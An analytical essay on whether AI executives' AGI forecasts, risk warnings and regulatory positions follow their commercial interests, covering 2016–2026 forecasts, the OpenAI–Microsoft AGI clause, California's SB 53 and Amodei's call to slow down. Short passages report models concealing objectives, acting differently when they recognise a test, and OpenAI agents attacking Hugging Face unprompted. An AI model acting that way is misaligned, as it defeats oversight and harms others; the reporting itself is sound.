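Musk's forecasts about AI in general have slipped much as his promises about self-driving cars did. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. In December 2025 he thought his company xAI might achieve AGI as soon as 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025). By August 2026 his forecast was the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, complains that Musk keeps moving the date back and always errs in the direction that raises his share price.

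Executives at other AI companies have made similar forecasts. The table includes Suleyman's from February 2026, to make the comparison complete.

| Speaker | Said | Forecast and definition | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | 2016 | A goal for five to ten years: "better than human level at all of the primary human senses", including general cognition | 2026 | Not met |
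| Elon Musk (xAI, Tesla) | Mid-2022 | AGI most likely by 2029 | 2029 | Not yet due |
| Musk | Apr 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | Dec 2025 | Not met |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | Mar 2025 | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | Sep 2025 | Late |
| Amodei | Mar 2025 | AI "may be" writing essentially all code in twelve months | Mar 2026 | Too hedged to score |
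| Amodei | Mar 2025 | Models that can do "anything you can do on a computer" in two, three or "maybe four" years | Mar 2029 | Not yet due |
| Musk | Early 2026 | "AI that is smarter than any human", perhaps in 2026 and no later than 2027 | Dec 2027 | Not yet due |
| Mustafa Suleyman (Microsoft) | Feb 2026 | Most tasks in computer-based jobs "fully automated" in 12 to 18 months | Aug 2027 | Not yet due |
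| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | Feb 2026 | Superintelligence possible within two years | Feb 2028 | Not yet due |
| Jensen Huang (Nvidia) | Mar 2026 | AGI is here, if it means AI that can create a $1 billion company | At once | No known example by September |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | May 2026 | AGI in 2029 or 2030 | 2030 | Not yet due |
| Musk | Aug 2026 | AI can do "anything digital (that doesn't require shaping atoms) at a superhuman level" | Dec 2027 | Not yet due |
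| Huang | Sep 2026 | OpenAI's Astra model is AGI; no definition given | At once | Disputed |

NDTV reported the forecasts by Altman and Hassabis, and ForkLog reported Musk's from early 2026. Zuckerberg's goal appears in The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that lists failed and pending forecasts. All the forecasts with deadlines that have clearly passed were too early. Forecasts of AGI could hardly have failed in any other way so far, so these errors don't clearly show the bias we would expect from people who gain from short timelines.

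Suppose 100 people forecast AGI dates spread evenly from 2022 to 2041, and AGI arrives at the end of 2031. Half the forecasts will prove too early and half too late. But at the end of 2026, 25 will have failed, all by being too early, because no forecast can prove too late until AGI arrives. The archive also includes failed forecasts by academics who had no AI company to promote. Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years, and in 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years.

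Musk's first forecast in the table gives his latest date. In 2022, before he founded xAI, he expected AGI by 2029, and Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, thought even that was too soon. Two years later, with an AI company of his own, he expected superhuman AI within about 20 months. His stake in the company may have shortened his timeline. The change also fits a simpler explanation, that he was responding to ChatGPT, which came out between the two forecasts. Many people with no company to promote shortened their timelines too.

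### Amodei's forecast about code

Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code is a better test than an AGI date, because it could have proved too cautious. He made it at a public Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025. According to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he expected programmers to keep deciding what to build and whether the design was secure, and thought AI would make them more productive as long as they had such work to do.

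Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, charitably scores the forecast on Anthropic's own code. A little over seven months after the forecast, the post estimated that AI was writing about half of the code that Anthropic's staff merged into shared projects, and 90% on a minority of teams. Amodei's range of three to six months suggests a best guess of about 4.5 months. The post estimated that reaching 90% would take 9 to 15 months, two to three times as long.

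The forecast looked less accurate for the software industry as a whole. When the deadline passed, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F and estimated from industry surveys that AI wrote only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production.

But this gap may have closed quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that by January 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were claiming that AI wrote all of their code. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisited the forecast on its anniversary in March and concluded that AI might well be writing 90% of new code by then, though it had no measurements. The blogger had expected to laugh at the forecast. If his conclusion was right, Amodei was wrong by months, compared with years for Musk's promises about cars.

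Amodei's later defence of the forecast is more damaging than the forecast itself, because he was describing the present. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, who runs Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all the company's code, Amodei replied that it was so "on many teams". Anthropic could have measured the share and published it. Redwood Research argues that Amodei had an incentive to imply both that his forecast had come true and that AI was progressing faster than it was.

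An accurate figure for the share of code written by AI can still exaggerate how much work AI has automated. Suppose a programmer writes 100 lines of code a day and then starts using AI to generate another 900 lines of throwaway scripts. AI now writes 90% of the code, but the programmer is writing as much as before. Daring Fireball makes a similar point about apps that nobody would have written without AI. A company that wants to show rapid automation can therefore choose a flattering measure without misreporting anything.

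Anthropic's next big forecast will be harder to check. *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress* records that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in August 2025 that powerful AI was on track to be "buildable end of 2026". Outsiders can't easily tell from a company's releases what it could have built.

### Definitions that suit the speaker

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's September announcement shows how a vague term can help sell a product. He wrote that Astra had achieved AGI after training on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counts this as Huang's third such announcement. In a March interview, Huang had set a low bar for AGI, requiring only an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. In the same interview, he said there was a zero percent chance that 100,000 such agents could build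 Nvidia, according to R&D World (2026).

Researchers have proposed stricter tests. Fortune (2026) describes one by a team that included Dan Hendrycks and Yoshua Bengio, which scores models in ten areas of human intelligence. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in August 2025, scored 57%. Astra is more recent and may score much higher, but Huang didn't say which test he thought it had passed.

When Altman said on a podcast in August 2026 that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines", he was talking about economic disruption. He had expected GPT-4, released in 2023, to threaten software businesses almost at once, and he now thought that people's habits and the economy's inertia would slow the transition. Asianet Newsable presented the remark as an admission that AI companies might have overestimated the industry's growth. It didn't commit Altman to a later date for AGI. In an interview reported on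 1 September, he said that a year earlier he hadn't thought OpenAI was on a short path to superintelligence, and added, "Now I think it may happen." Both statements can be true if AI improves quickly and companies adopt it slowly.

### How forecasters with less at stake compare

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and *superforecasters*, who have excellent records on earlier questions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree AGI existed before 2100. If it did arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, about 20 years later than Hassabis's date. Part of the gap comes from the survey's demanding definition, which requires AI to outperform a professional in the top tenth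 of every mainly non-physical occupation.

The panel's first report also contrasted its members' forecasts with those of company leaders. In Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI predict human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, while the average expert gave only 23% to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030. The 23% is hard to interpret because, as a reader of *Introducing LEAP* objected, the question asked what percentage of panellists would later choose that scenario as the closest to reality. A panellist certain that 23% would choose it gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that everybody will.

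If the AI industry attracted optimists or made its staff more optimistic, its staff should forecast faster progress than academics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found no such systematic difference among its panelists, although nearly all their forecasts were for much slower progress than the heads of AI laboratories were predicting. The optimism seems to be concentrated among executives, who have the largest stakes and the largest audiences. But executives also see unreleased models, and the panel's industry members may not work at the leading laboratories, so either stakes or information could explain the gap.

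Some independent forecasters' timelines are much closer to the executives'. The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. Its researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026). The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened their timelines slightly again. The project also has an interest in short timelines, because they bring it attention and make its policy proposals look urgent. But it published later dates in the same year that *AI 2027* appeared, which is some evidence that it wasn't just serving that interest.

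Bond investors are a different comparison group because they lose money when they are wrong. Basil Halperin, an economist quoted by Roytburg, estimates that each percentage point of extra economic growth should add about a point to real interest rates (rates after inflation). If investors believed Altman and Amodei's talk of growth of 5%, 10% or more, real rates should be near 10%, but they are far lower. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term US government bond yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points around major model releases.

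Halperin thinks this pattern suggests that the releases disappointed investors. His own remarks about shares point to another possible explanation. Investors who find a new model frightening may buy government bonds for safety, which would also push yields down.

### Where each side was wrong

Executives have predicted general intelligence and AI's effects on the economy too early, while outsiders have underestimated how quickly models would improve on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A forecaster with no stake in an outcome can still be badly wrong about it.

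Both errors could come from the gap between tests and ordinary work. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (2026), a podcast episode, treats this gap as one of the biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. Benchmark tasks are clean and have clear answers, whereas an AI that manages a real shop has to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. An executive who assumes that success on benchmarks will soon carry over to ordinary work will forecast too early a date. A sceptic who sees models struggle with ordinary work may wrongly infer that they will also do badly on tests.

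A listener could therefore lean towards the companies' view on whether a model will pass a difficult test next year, but towards later dates than theirs for when it might take over a profession. This is only a rough guide, because the executives and the panel haven't forecast the same questions with the same definitions.

### Do timelines shorten when companies need money?

Critics often suspect that executives shorten their timelines when they want investors' money. Nobody seems to have tested this properly. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions gives the dates of forecasts but doesn't appear to match them to funding rounds. Keegan and Molla tracked executives' AGI predictions in *When is AGI coming?* (2025) and found that their definitions of AGI varied widely. FutureSearch (2026) charts how forecasts have changed, but mostly covers specialist forecasters, because famous people in AI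 seldom make specific predictions and rarely update them.

Forecasts that came shortly before a funding round are easy to find. Suppose a company raises money four times in two years, and we count a match whenever its chief executive gives a short timeline within two months before or after a round. The four windows could cover 16 of the 24 months, so two thirds of forecasts made on random dates would match. Executives also give more interviews when they are raising money, which would increase the number of matches even if their forecasts never changed.

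Technical progress can also make timeline claims match commercial interests, because a much better model makes AGI look closer and attracts investors at the same time. Between late 2024 and January 2025, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all began to sound more confident that AGI was near. OpenAI had just shown o3, a model much better at reasoning. Altman and Amodei ran companies that depended on outside investors, but Hassabis worked for Google, which could pay for AI out of its profits. Even so, his estimate fell from perhaps ten years to between three and five. It has hardly changed since, and the forecast he gave in May 2026 still falls around the end of that range.

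A proper test would need regular forecasts from each executive under a fixed definition of AGI, and the dates when fundraising talks began and were announced. It would also need a comparison group that sees the same technical news, such as the forecasters on Metaculus or the AI Futures Project. Suppose an executive's AGI date moves 12 months closer in the half-year before a share sale, while the comparison group's moves 9 months closer. The sale might account for at most the other 3 months. Researchers would have to repeat this comparison for dozens of funding rounds, and decide in advance how close in time a forecast must be to a round to count.

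Altman's two statements in 2026 show how flexible the theory is without such rules. In August, when OpenAI had reportedly postponed its own share offering to 2027 and was behind Anthropic in revenue, he said everyone had been too ambitious. A few weeks later, as OpenAI prepared to release Astra, he said superintelligence might be close. Someone could explain the first statement by the postponement and the second by the launch. But the first didn't obviously help OpenAI, since some investors already doubted that AI spending would pay off. The technology commentator Ed Zitron mocked Altman for saying "the worst thing" at the worst time.

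Musk's claims are even harder to test this way, because Tesla's shares trade every day and he always has a share price to support. In March 2026 he said Tesla would be one of the companies to reach AGI (Molla, *Musk says Tesla will be one of first companies to reach AGI*).

### When a contract depended on AGI

For several years, an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology in return for investment, but only until OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI therefore stood to gain directly from declaring AGI early, and Microsoft from denying that it had been achieved.

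*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Microsoft tried to define AGI precisely. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable ...", which is open to dispute. A 2023 agreement reportedly said OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This protected Microsoft from a premature declaration of AGI, but it also meant that a highly capable model would not qualify if it couldn't generate enough profit.

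In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified a declaration or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. Neither company could settle the question alone, although both still had reasons to try to persuade the panel.

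The clause seems to have ended on 27 April 2026, when OpenAI and Microsoft announced an amended agreement. Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue through 2030, up to an undisclosed cap, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. These payments are now "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Under the published terms, neither company gains from a declaration of AGI. If a declaration could still stop the payments, it would save OpenAI about $5.4 billion for each year it came early, based on revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

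The end of the clause is a small test of whether it affected what the companies said. If it did, we would expect Microsoft to have played down AI's progress before April 2026, and OpenAI to have had less reason to talk it up afterwards. Suleyman made his 18-month forecast in February and Altman made his remark about superintelligence in September, both contrary to what we would expect. However, Suleyman's forecast was about automating office tasks, which isn't AGI under the contract, and two statements are far too few to rule out an effect.

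### Recruits

A short timeline may also help a company hire. Employees receive shares, and someone who expects AGI in three years will expect those shares to rise soon. People who want to influence how AI develops may feel they have to join now or miss their chance.

Musk's hiring appeal of January 2026 is one example, but there is little evidence that forecasts attract applicants. Some forecasts might deter them, since a young programmer may hesitate to join a company that expects AI to write all its code. According to Fortune, Boris Cherny, who leads a coding team at Anthropic, wrote that his team now hires mostly generalists because many traditional programming skills matter less when AI handles the details.

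Employees don't always correct exaggerated claims, even though they can see how good the models are. Redwood Research reports that an Anthropic employee repeated the 90% figure at a conference, and says Anthropic's leaders haven't corrected some flattering misconceptions among their own staff. Its post relies partly on private conversations, which outsiders can't check.

### Companies that profit from a slower story

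Other businesses gain when people expect AI to advance slowly. For example, a firm that sells software subscriptions would like investors to believe Altman's account, in which customers keep using the same tools.

Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, has an unusually direct stake in how soon AI will outperform them. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey that asked superforecasters when AI would beat their benchmark on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment objects to calling their answers "bullish" and argues that the institute's full report is much more cautious than its summary. It also argues that combining superforecasters with AI will produce the best results, a view that suits its business. Its complaint about the summary may still be right, and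 anyone can check it against the full report.

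## Do claims about AI's dangers follow the interests of those who make them?

Many critics think AI companies that warn about their own products are serving their own interests, even though the warnings seem to go against them. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain who now invests in AI startups, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. The same month Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI.

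In 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then advising President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Regulatory capture* means that regulation comes to serve the firms it governs. Sacks was replying to an essay by Jack Clark of Anthropic, who wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature" (Quartz, *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*). *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups.

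Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei published a rebuttal, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Hassabis had earlier told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's remarks. Geoffrey Hinton gave Ng the most concrete answer, which was that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. His departure is hard to explain if big companies made the threat up.

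The accusers also had interests at stake. Ng and Sacks invested in startups that new rules might burden, and LeCun's employer gave its models away, so restrictions on open models would have hurt it directly.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In a 1983 article, the economist Bruce Yandle described how a rule can attract both principled and self-interested supporters. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in some American states. Baptists supported the bans because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because they closed legal competitors for a day. The Baptists also gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the bans. In 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the model to AI, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and AI executives as the bootleggers.

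A rule can help a large company by costing its smaller rivals a larger share of their revenue. Suppose a safety law costs every company it covers $5 million a year. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion between July and September 2026, according to Mowshowitz. At that rate, the law would cost Anthropic less than 0.01% of its annual revenue, while a startup with $10 million in annual revenue would lose half of it.

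But legislators can exempt smaller companies. California's SB 53, the main state law that Anthropic had endorsed when Sacks attacked the company, puts its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In this example, the startup would avoid those duties, and the smallest company subject to them would pay 1% of its revenue. The charge that Anthropic was using this law to crush startups is weak, though Anthropic could still gain an advantage over rivals just above the threshold.

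Yandle's model explains why a law finds enough support to pass. It doesn't show that the law is bad, since Sunday drinking may have done real harm whoever profited from the ban. The model is also hard to apply to AI because one executive can be both Baptist and bootlegger, and even he may not know how much each motive matters.

### Do warnings draw attention away from present harms?

*AGI Hype*, an essay on AI companies' incentives, argues that companies gain when policymakers concentrate on AGI. If AGI never arrives, rules aimed at it would leave companies free to profit from existing AI, while rules aimed at existing AI would restrict them. If AGI does arrive, the effect of either kind of rule on companies is unclear. A company that cares only about profit should therefore steer legislators towards AGI.

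The argument that warnings of existential risk distract from AI's present harms holds only if attention to one danger reduces attention to the other. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested this in experiments with more than 10,000 members of the public, published in 2025. People who read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence worried more about that threat but no less about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Legislators have less time than survey respondents, so they might still neglect one danger for the other, but in the autumn of 2025 California enacted both SB 53, which deals with catastrophic risks, and a law on companion chatbots.

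In reply to a commenter, the essayist agreed that the danger from AGI might be real and asked only that legislators consult researchers outside the industry before deciding.

### The opposite charge: playing danger down

Most technology executives played down the risk of extinction from AI in 2023 and 2024, which we would not expect if spreading that fear were good for business. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about AGI, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought AI was more likely to save people than destroy them. Talk of extinction came mainly from the heads of specialised AI laboratories and from Musk. Zuckerberg reportedly invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want legislators to think companies like Facebook would harm the world.

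Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's prospectus plays down danger, in part by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating control of AI as an ordinary engineering problem. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus contains little about the risks to anyone other than investors.

The length of the risk section in Anthropic's IPO filing shows very little about how dangerous the company thinks AI is. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares it with 15,600 words in Meta's filing, but also with 50,400 in that of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that isn't seen as a threat to humanity. The law penalises omissions, so lawyers add more. The section's contents are more informative. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic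 told investors its models had become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline. A company trying only to reassure customers would have preferred to leave out these disclosures.

### Job losses before and after the share offering

In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, and repeated the forecast in January 2026. On 1 June, Anthropic announced that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus. Around then, The Blaze's *Now our tech lords are saying AI won't take everyone's jobs* accused the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic of abandoning their warnings because investors wouldn't buy shares in companies the public blamed for mass unemployment.

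The same article offers other explanations. Companies that had replaced workers were getting poor results, AI had proved expensive to run, and students were booing commencement speakers who mentioned it. Any of these could change an honest forecaster's mind or make a dishonest one more careful. An approaching share offering can't be the only reason, because Suleyman also softened his message between February and October 2026, and Microsoft had been a public company for four decades. Amodei still listed "serious economic disruption" among AI's risks in September, although he didn't give a number.

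Investors may not even want reassurance about jobs. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was telling them about a potential market of $30 trillion. That is roughly a quarter of the world's annual output, and it is hard to see how AI could earn so much without doing a great deal of work that people are now paid to do. An investor who believes the $30 trillion figure should expect large changes in employment, whatever the company's executives say in interviews.

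### Thresholds that a company judges for itself

AI companies also make claims about danger when they classify their models. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* explains that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires additional safeguards for models that reach specified levels of capability. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar policies. Each company decides whether its own models have reached the threshold. Because reaching it would mean paying for safeguards or delaying a product, the company has a reason to conclude that a model falls just short.

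Companies have sometimes acted against that interest. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold for them. It later limited the release of Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, and told investors that this might have cost it revenue, according to NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom*. But calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises its abilities, and outsiders who can't use the model can't check the claim.

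Even an honest company can get its classification wrong. NDTV Profit reports that some of Anthropic's models behaved differently when they seemed to recognise a test. A model that does this could look safer than it is, and the company might not notice. The law may not help much if companies write their own safety documents. Mowshowitz says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate policy for its real decisions.

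### Did the claim come before the interest?

An interest can't have caused a belief that came before it. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei points out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he worked on AI's risks in 2016, long before Anthropic existed. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper from that year on how AI systems could cause accidents.

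This makes it unlikely that either man invented the danger to sell a product. Their present statements still may not be candid, because a company can influence how strongly its founder expresses an old belief. In 2015 Altman said AI would "probably, most likely" lead to the end of the world. In November 2023, when ChatGPT was a year old, he said he didn't think people would go extinct. He may have learned something reassuring from the models, but we would also expect this change from a man who now had customers and regulators to calm.

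The claims of people who dismiss the danger match their interests a little more closely. Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, when Facebook had run an AI laboratory for more than two years. Ng, who was running AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, said in 2015 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. But Amodei was also working for technology companies in 2016, and many AI researchers with the same employers disagreed about the danger, so their salaries can't explain the disagreement.

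### Do people without the interest agree?

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster was 5%, and many respondents thought the risk was negligible. Most had no AI company to promote, though researchers who worried about the subject may have been more likely to reply. The survey supports the view that the danger deserves attention, but not the 10% to 25% that Nolan gives as Amodei's own estimate.

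It is hard to find anyone with no stake at all:

- METR, which Amodei names as a possible evaluator for AI companies, would gain access and influence from his plan. Karpf quotes a critic who thinks METR "is not meaningfully independent" of Anthropic.
- Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies much of the money for the safety funder Coefficient Giving, was an early investor in Anthropic.
- Yoshua Bengio runs LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safer AI and would find it harder to raise money if people stopped worrying.
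- LeCun left Meta to start a company whose approach differs from today's language models, so he gains if people think those models are a dead end.
- Karpf writes that he has made a habit of dissecting technology executives' manifestos, and a sceptic with that reputation would find it awkward to praise one.

Agreement about AI's dangers is most informative when it comes from people with different interests. Hinton gave up a job at Google. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague who remained at the company estimated the chance of extinction at above 10%. Anthropic was about to sell shares, and an ordinary employee would want the sale to go well. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* mentions the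 possibility that the resignation was part of an orchestrated campaign, but offers no evidence for it.

### Does the speaker back rules that would bind the speaker?

A company that believes its own warnings should accept rules that limit it. The table shows where five companies stood on two California bills, New York's RAISE Act, and *federal preemption*, a national law that overrides state laws. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic risks and allowed the state to sue over serious harm. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Companies often leave opposition to trade groups, so a dash means only that the company's own position is unclear.

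| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | Federal preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then said benefits probably outweighed costs | Endorsed | Clark criticised the bill; company welcomed the signed law | Fought a 2025 attempt; wants states free to go further |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Lobbied against; welcomed it once signed | Welcomed the signed law | Supported in 2025 |
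| Google | Opposed | — | — | Supported in 2025 |
| Meta | Opposed | Lobbied against; called it a positive step once signed | — | Lobbied for it in 2025 |
| xAI | Musk supported it | — | — | Unclear, but sued over Colorado's AI law |

Lansing (2026) writes in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that Anthropic "publicly opposed" SB 1047. That fairly describes the company's July 2024 letter, in which it withheld support unless legislators weakened parts of the bill. Lansing leaves out the August letter, which Anthropic wrote after legislators had made some of those changes.

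The SB 1047 column is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the capture charge. OpenAI and Google fought the bill, even though Altman and Hassabis had both signed a public statement in 2023 that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. If their warnings were meant to produce rules that only the largest companies could afford, OpenAI and Google should have welcomed the bill. Their opposition fits better with wanting to be known as responsible without being regulated, or with sincerely preferring national rules to state ones.

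Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks, because the law mostly required what Anthropic already did. Karpf thinks the company has consistently asked for regulation that gives it an advantage. Its position on preemption and liability goes more against its interests. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that complying with it shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. Anthropic would then face stricter state laws and damages that a purely self-interested company would try to avoid.

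Other companies' trade groups are still working for a single national standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one such group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, asked Connecticut's governor in May to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it. The main bill in the House of Representatives would originally have barred states from adding their own rules on audits and incident reports. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, said in November that stronger state laws would survive. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who runs the association, argued in December that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most. He may be right, but the association's members include some of the largest companies in the world.

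Anthropic has also lost business because of its positions. It refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using them. The company warned investors that its views on safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). The Pentagon dispute shows that Anthropic will give up money to restrict how people use its AI, but it is only indirect evidence of what the company's leaders believe about the risk of extinction.

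### The call to slow down

All of these tests apply to the most prominent warning of 2026. In September, Amodei asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). His first reason was that AI was now helping to build its successors, which he thought had sped up progress drastically since about the summer. His second was that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being instructed to.

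His plan had three steps. First, each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with help from governments, on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which doesn't require it to slow down. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't limit its pace unless the rest of the industry does.

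A leading company has good reason to favor a slowdown that applies to everyone. Suppose it is six months ahead of a rival and both improve at the same rate. If the leader alone halves its pace, the rival catches up in a year. If both halve their pace, the rival never catches up and takes a year, instead of six months, to reach the leader's current position. A leader who sincerely fears disaster and one who wants only to protect its market would therefore make the same proposal. Karpf, who believes Amodei is sincere, still thinks the plan amounts to "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public.

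The timing also fits both readings. Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. That argument is reasonable, but Anthropic was also behind OpenAI in 2023 and ahead of it in revenue by the summer of 2026.

Amodei's later conduct counts slightly in his favour. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 145% to 45% in the third quarter, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, and Mowshowitz writes that the company struggled against OpenAI. If Amodei had wanted only to freeze a lead, he should have lost some enthusiasm for limits. Instead, he proposed binding legislation in November, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's business depends on that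 kind of self-improvement, so such a limit could hurt it badly. But the limit would also hurt every rival, and one slow quarter is weak evidence of his motives.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported Amodei's September essay. Musk's support is the most surprising, because xAI was behind and a slowdown might have kept it there. According to Outlook India, he soon added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A company that was behind could agree to withhold capabilities and still keep catching up in private.

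The governments that would have had to enforce a slowdown were hostile to it. Alberto reports that Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. Each government had a stake in its answer, because a freeze would keep China behind and Trump had made American leadership in AI one of his main policies.

The promise Anthropic made on its own is the easiest to check. It has begun working with evaluators, but Mowshowitz says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave them the full access it had promised, partly to protect commercial secrets. Karpf predicts that evaluators who earn far less than the engineers working beside them will eventually apply to join them. He also argues that these evaluators lack the legal authority that bank supervisors have.

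The warnings don't seem to have put investors off. NDTV Profit reported that by the fourth day of Anthropic's investor presentations, orders had reached about six times the number of shares on sale, and the top of the price range valued the company at about $1.4 trillion. That was well below the $2 trillion some shareholders had hoped for in August, but Hürriyet Daily News attributes the fall to slower growth. If warning of catastrophe does a company little harm with investors, the warning is weak evidence of whether the company was sincere.

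### What the incidents of 2026 add

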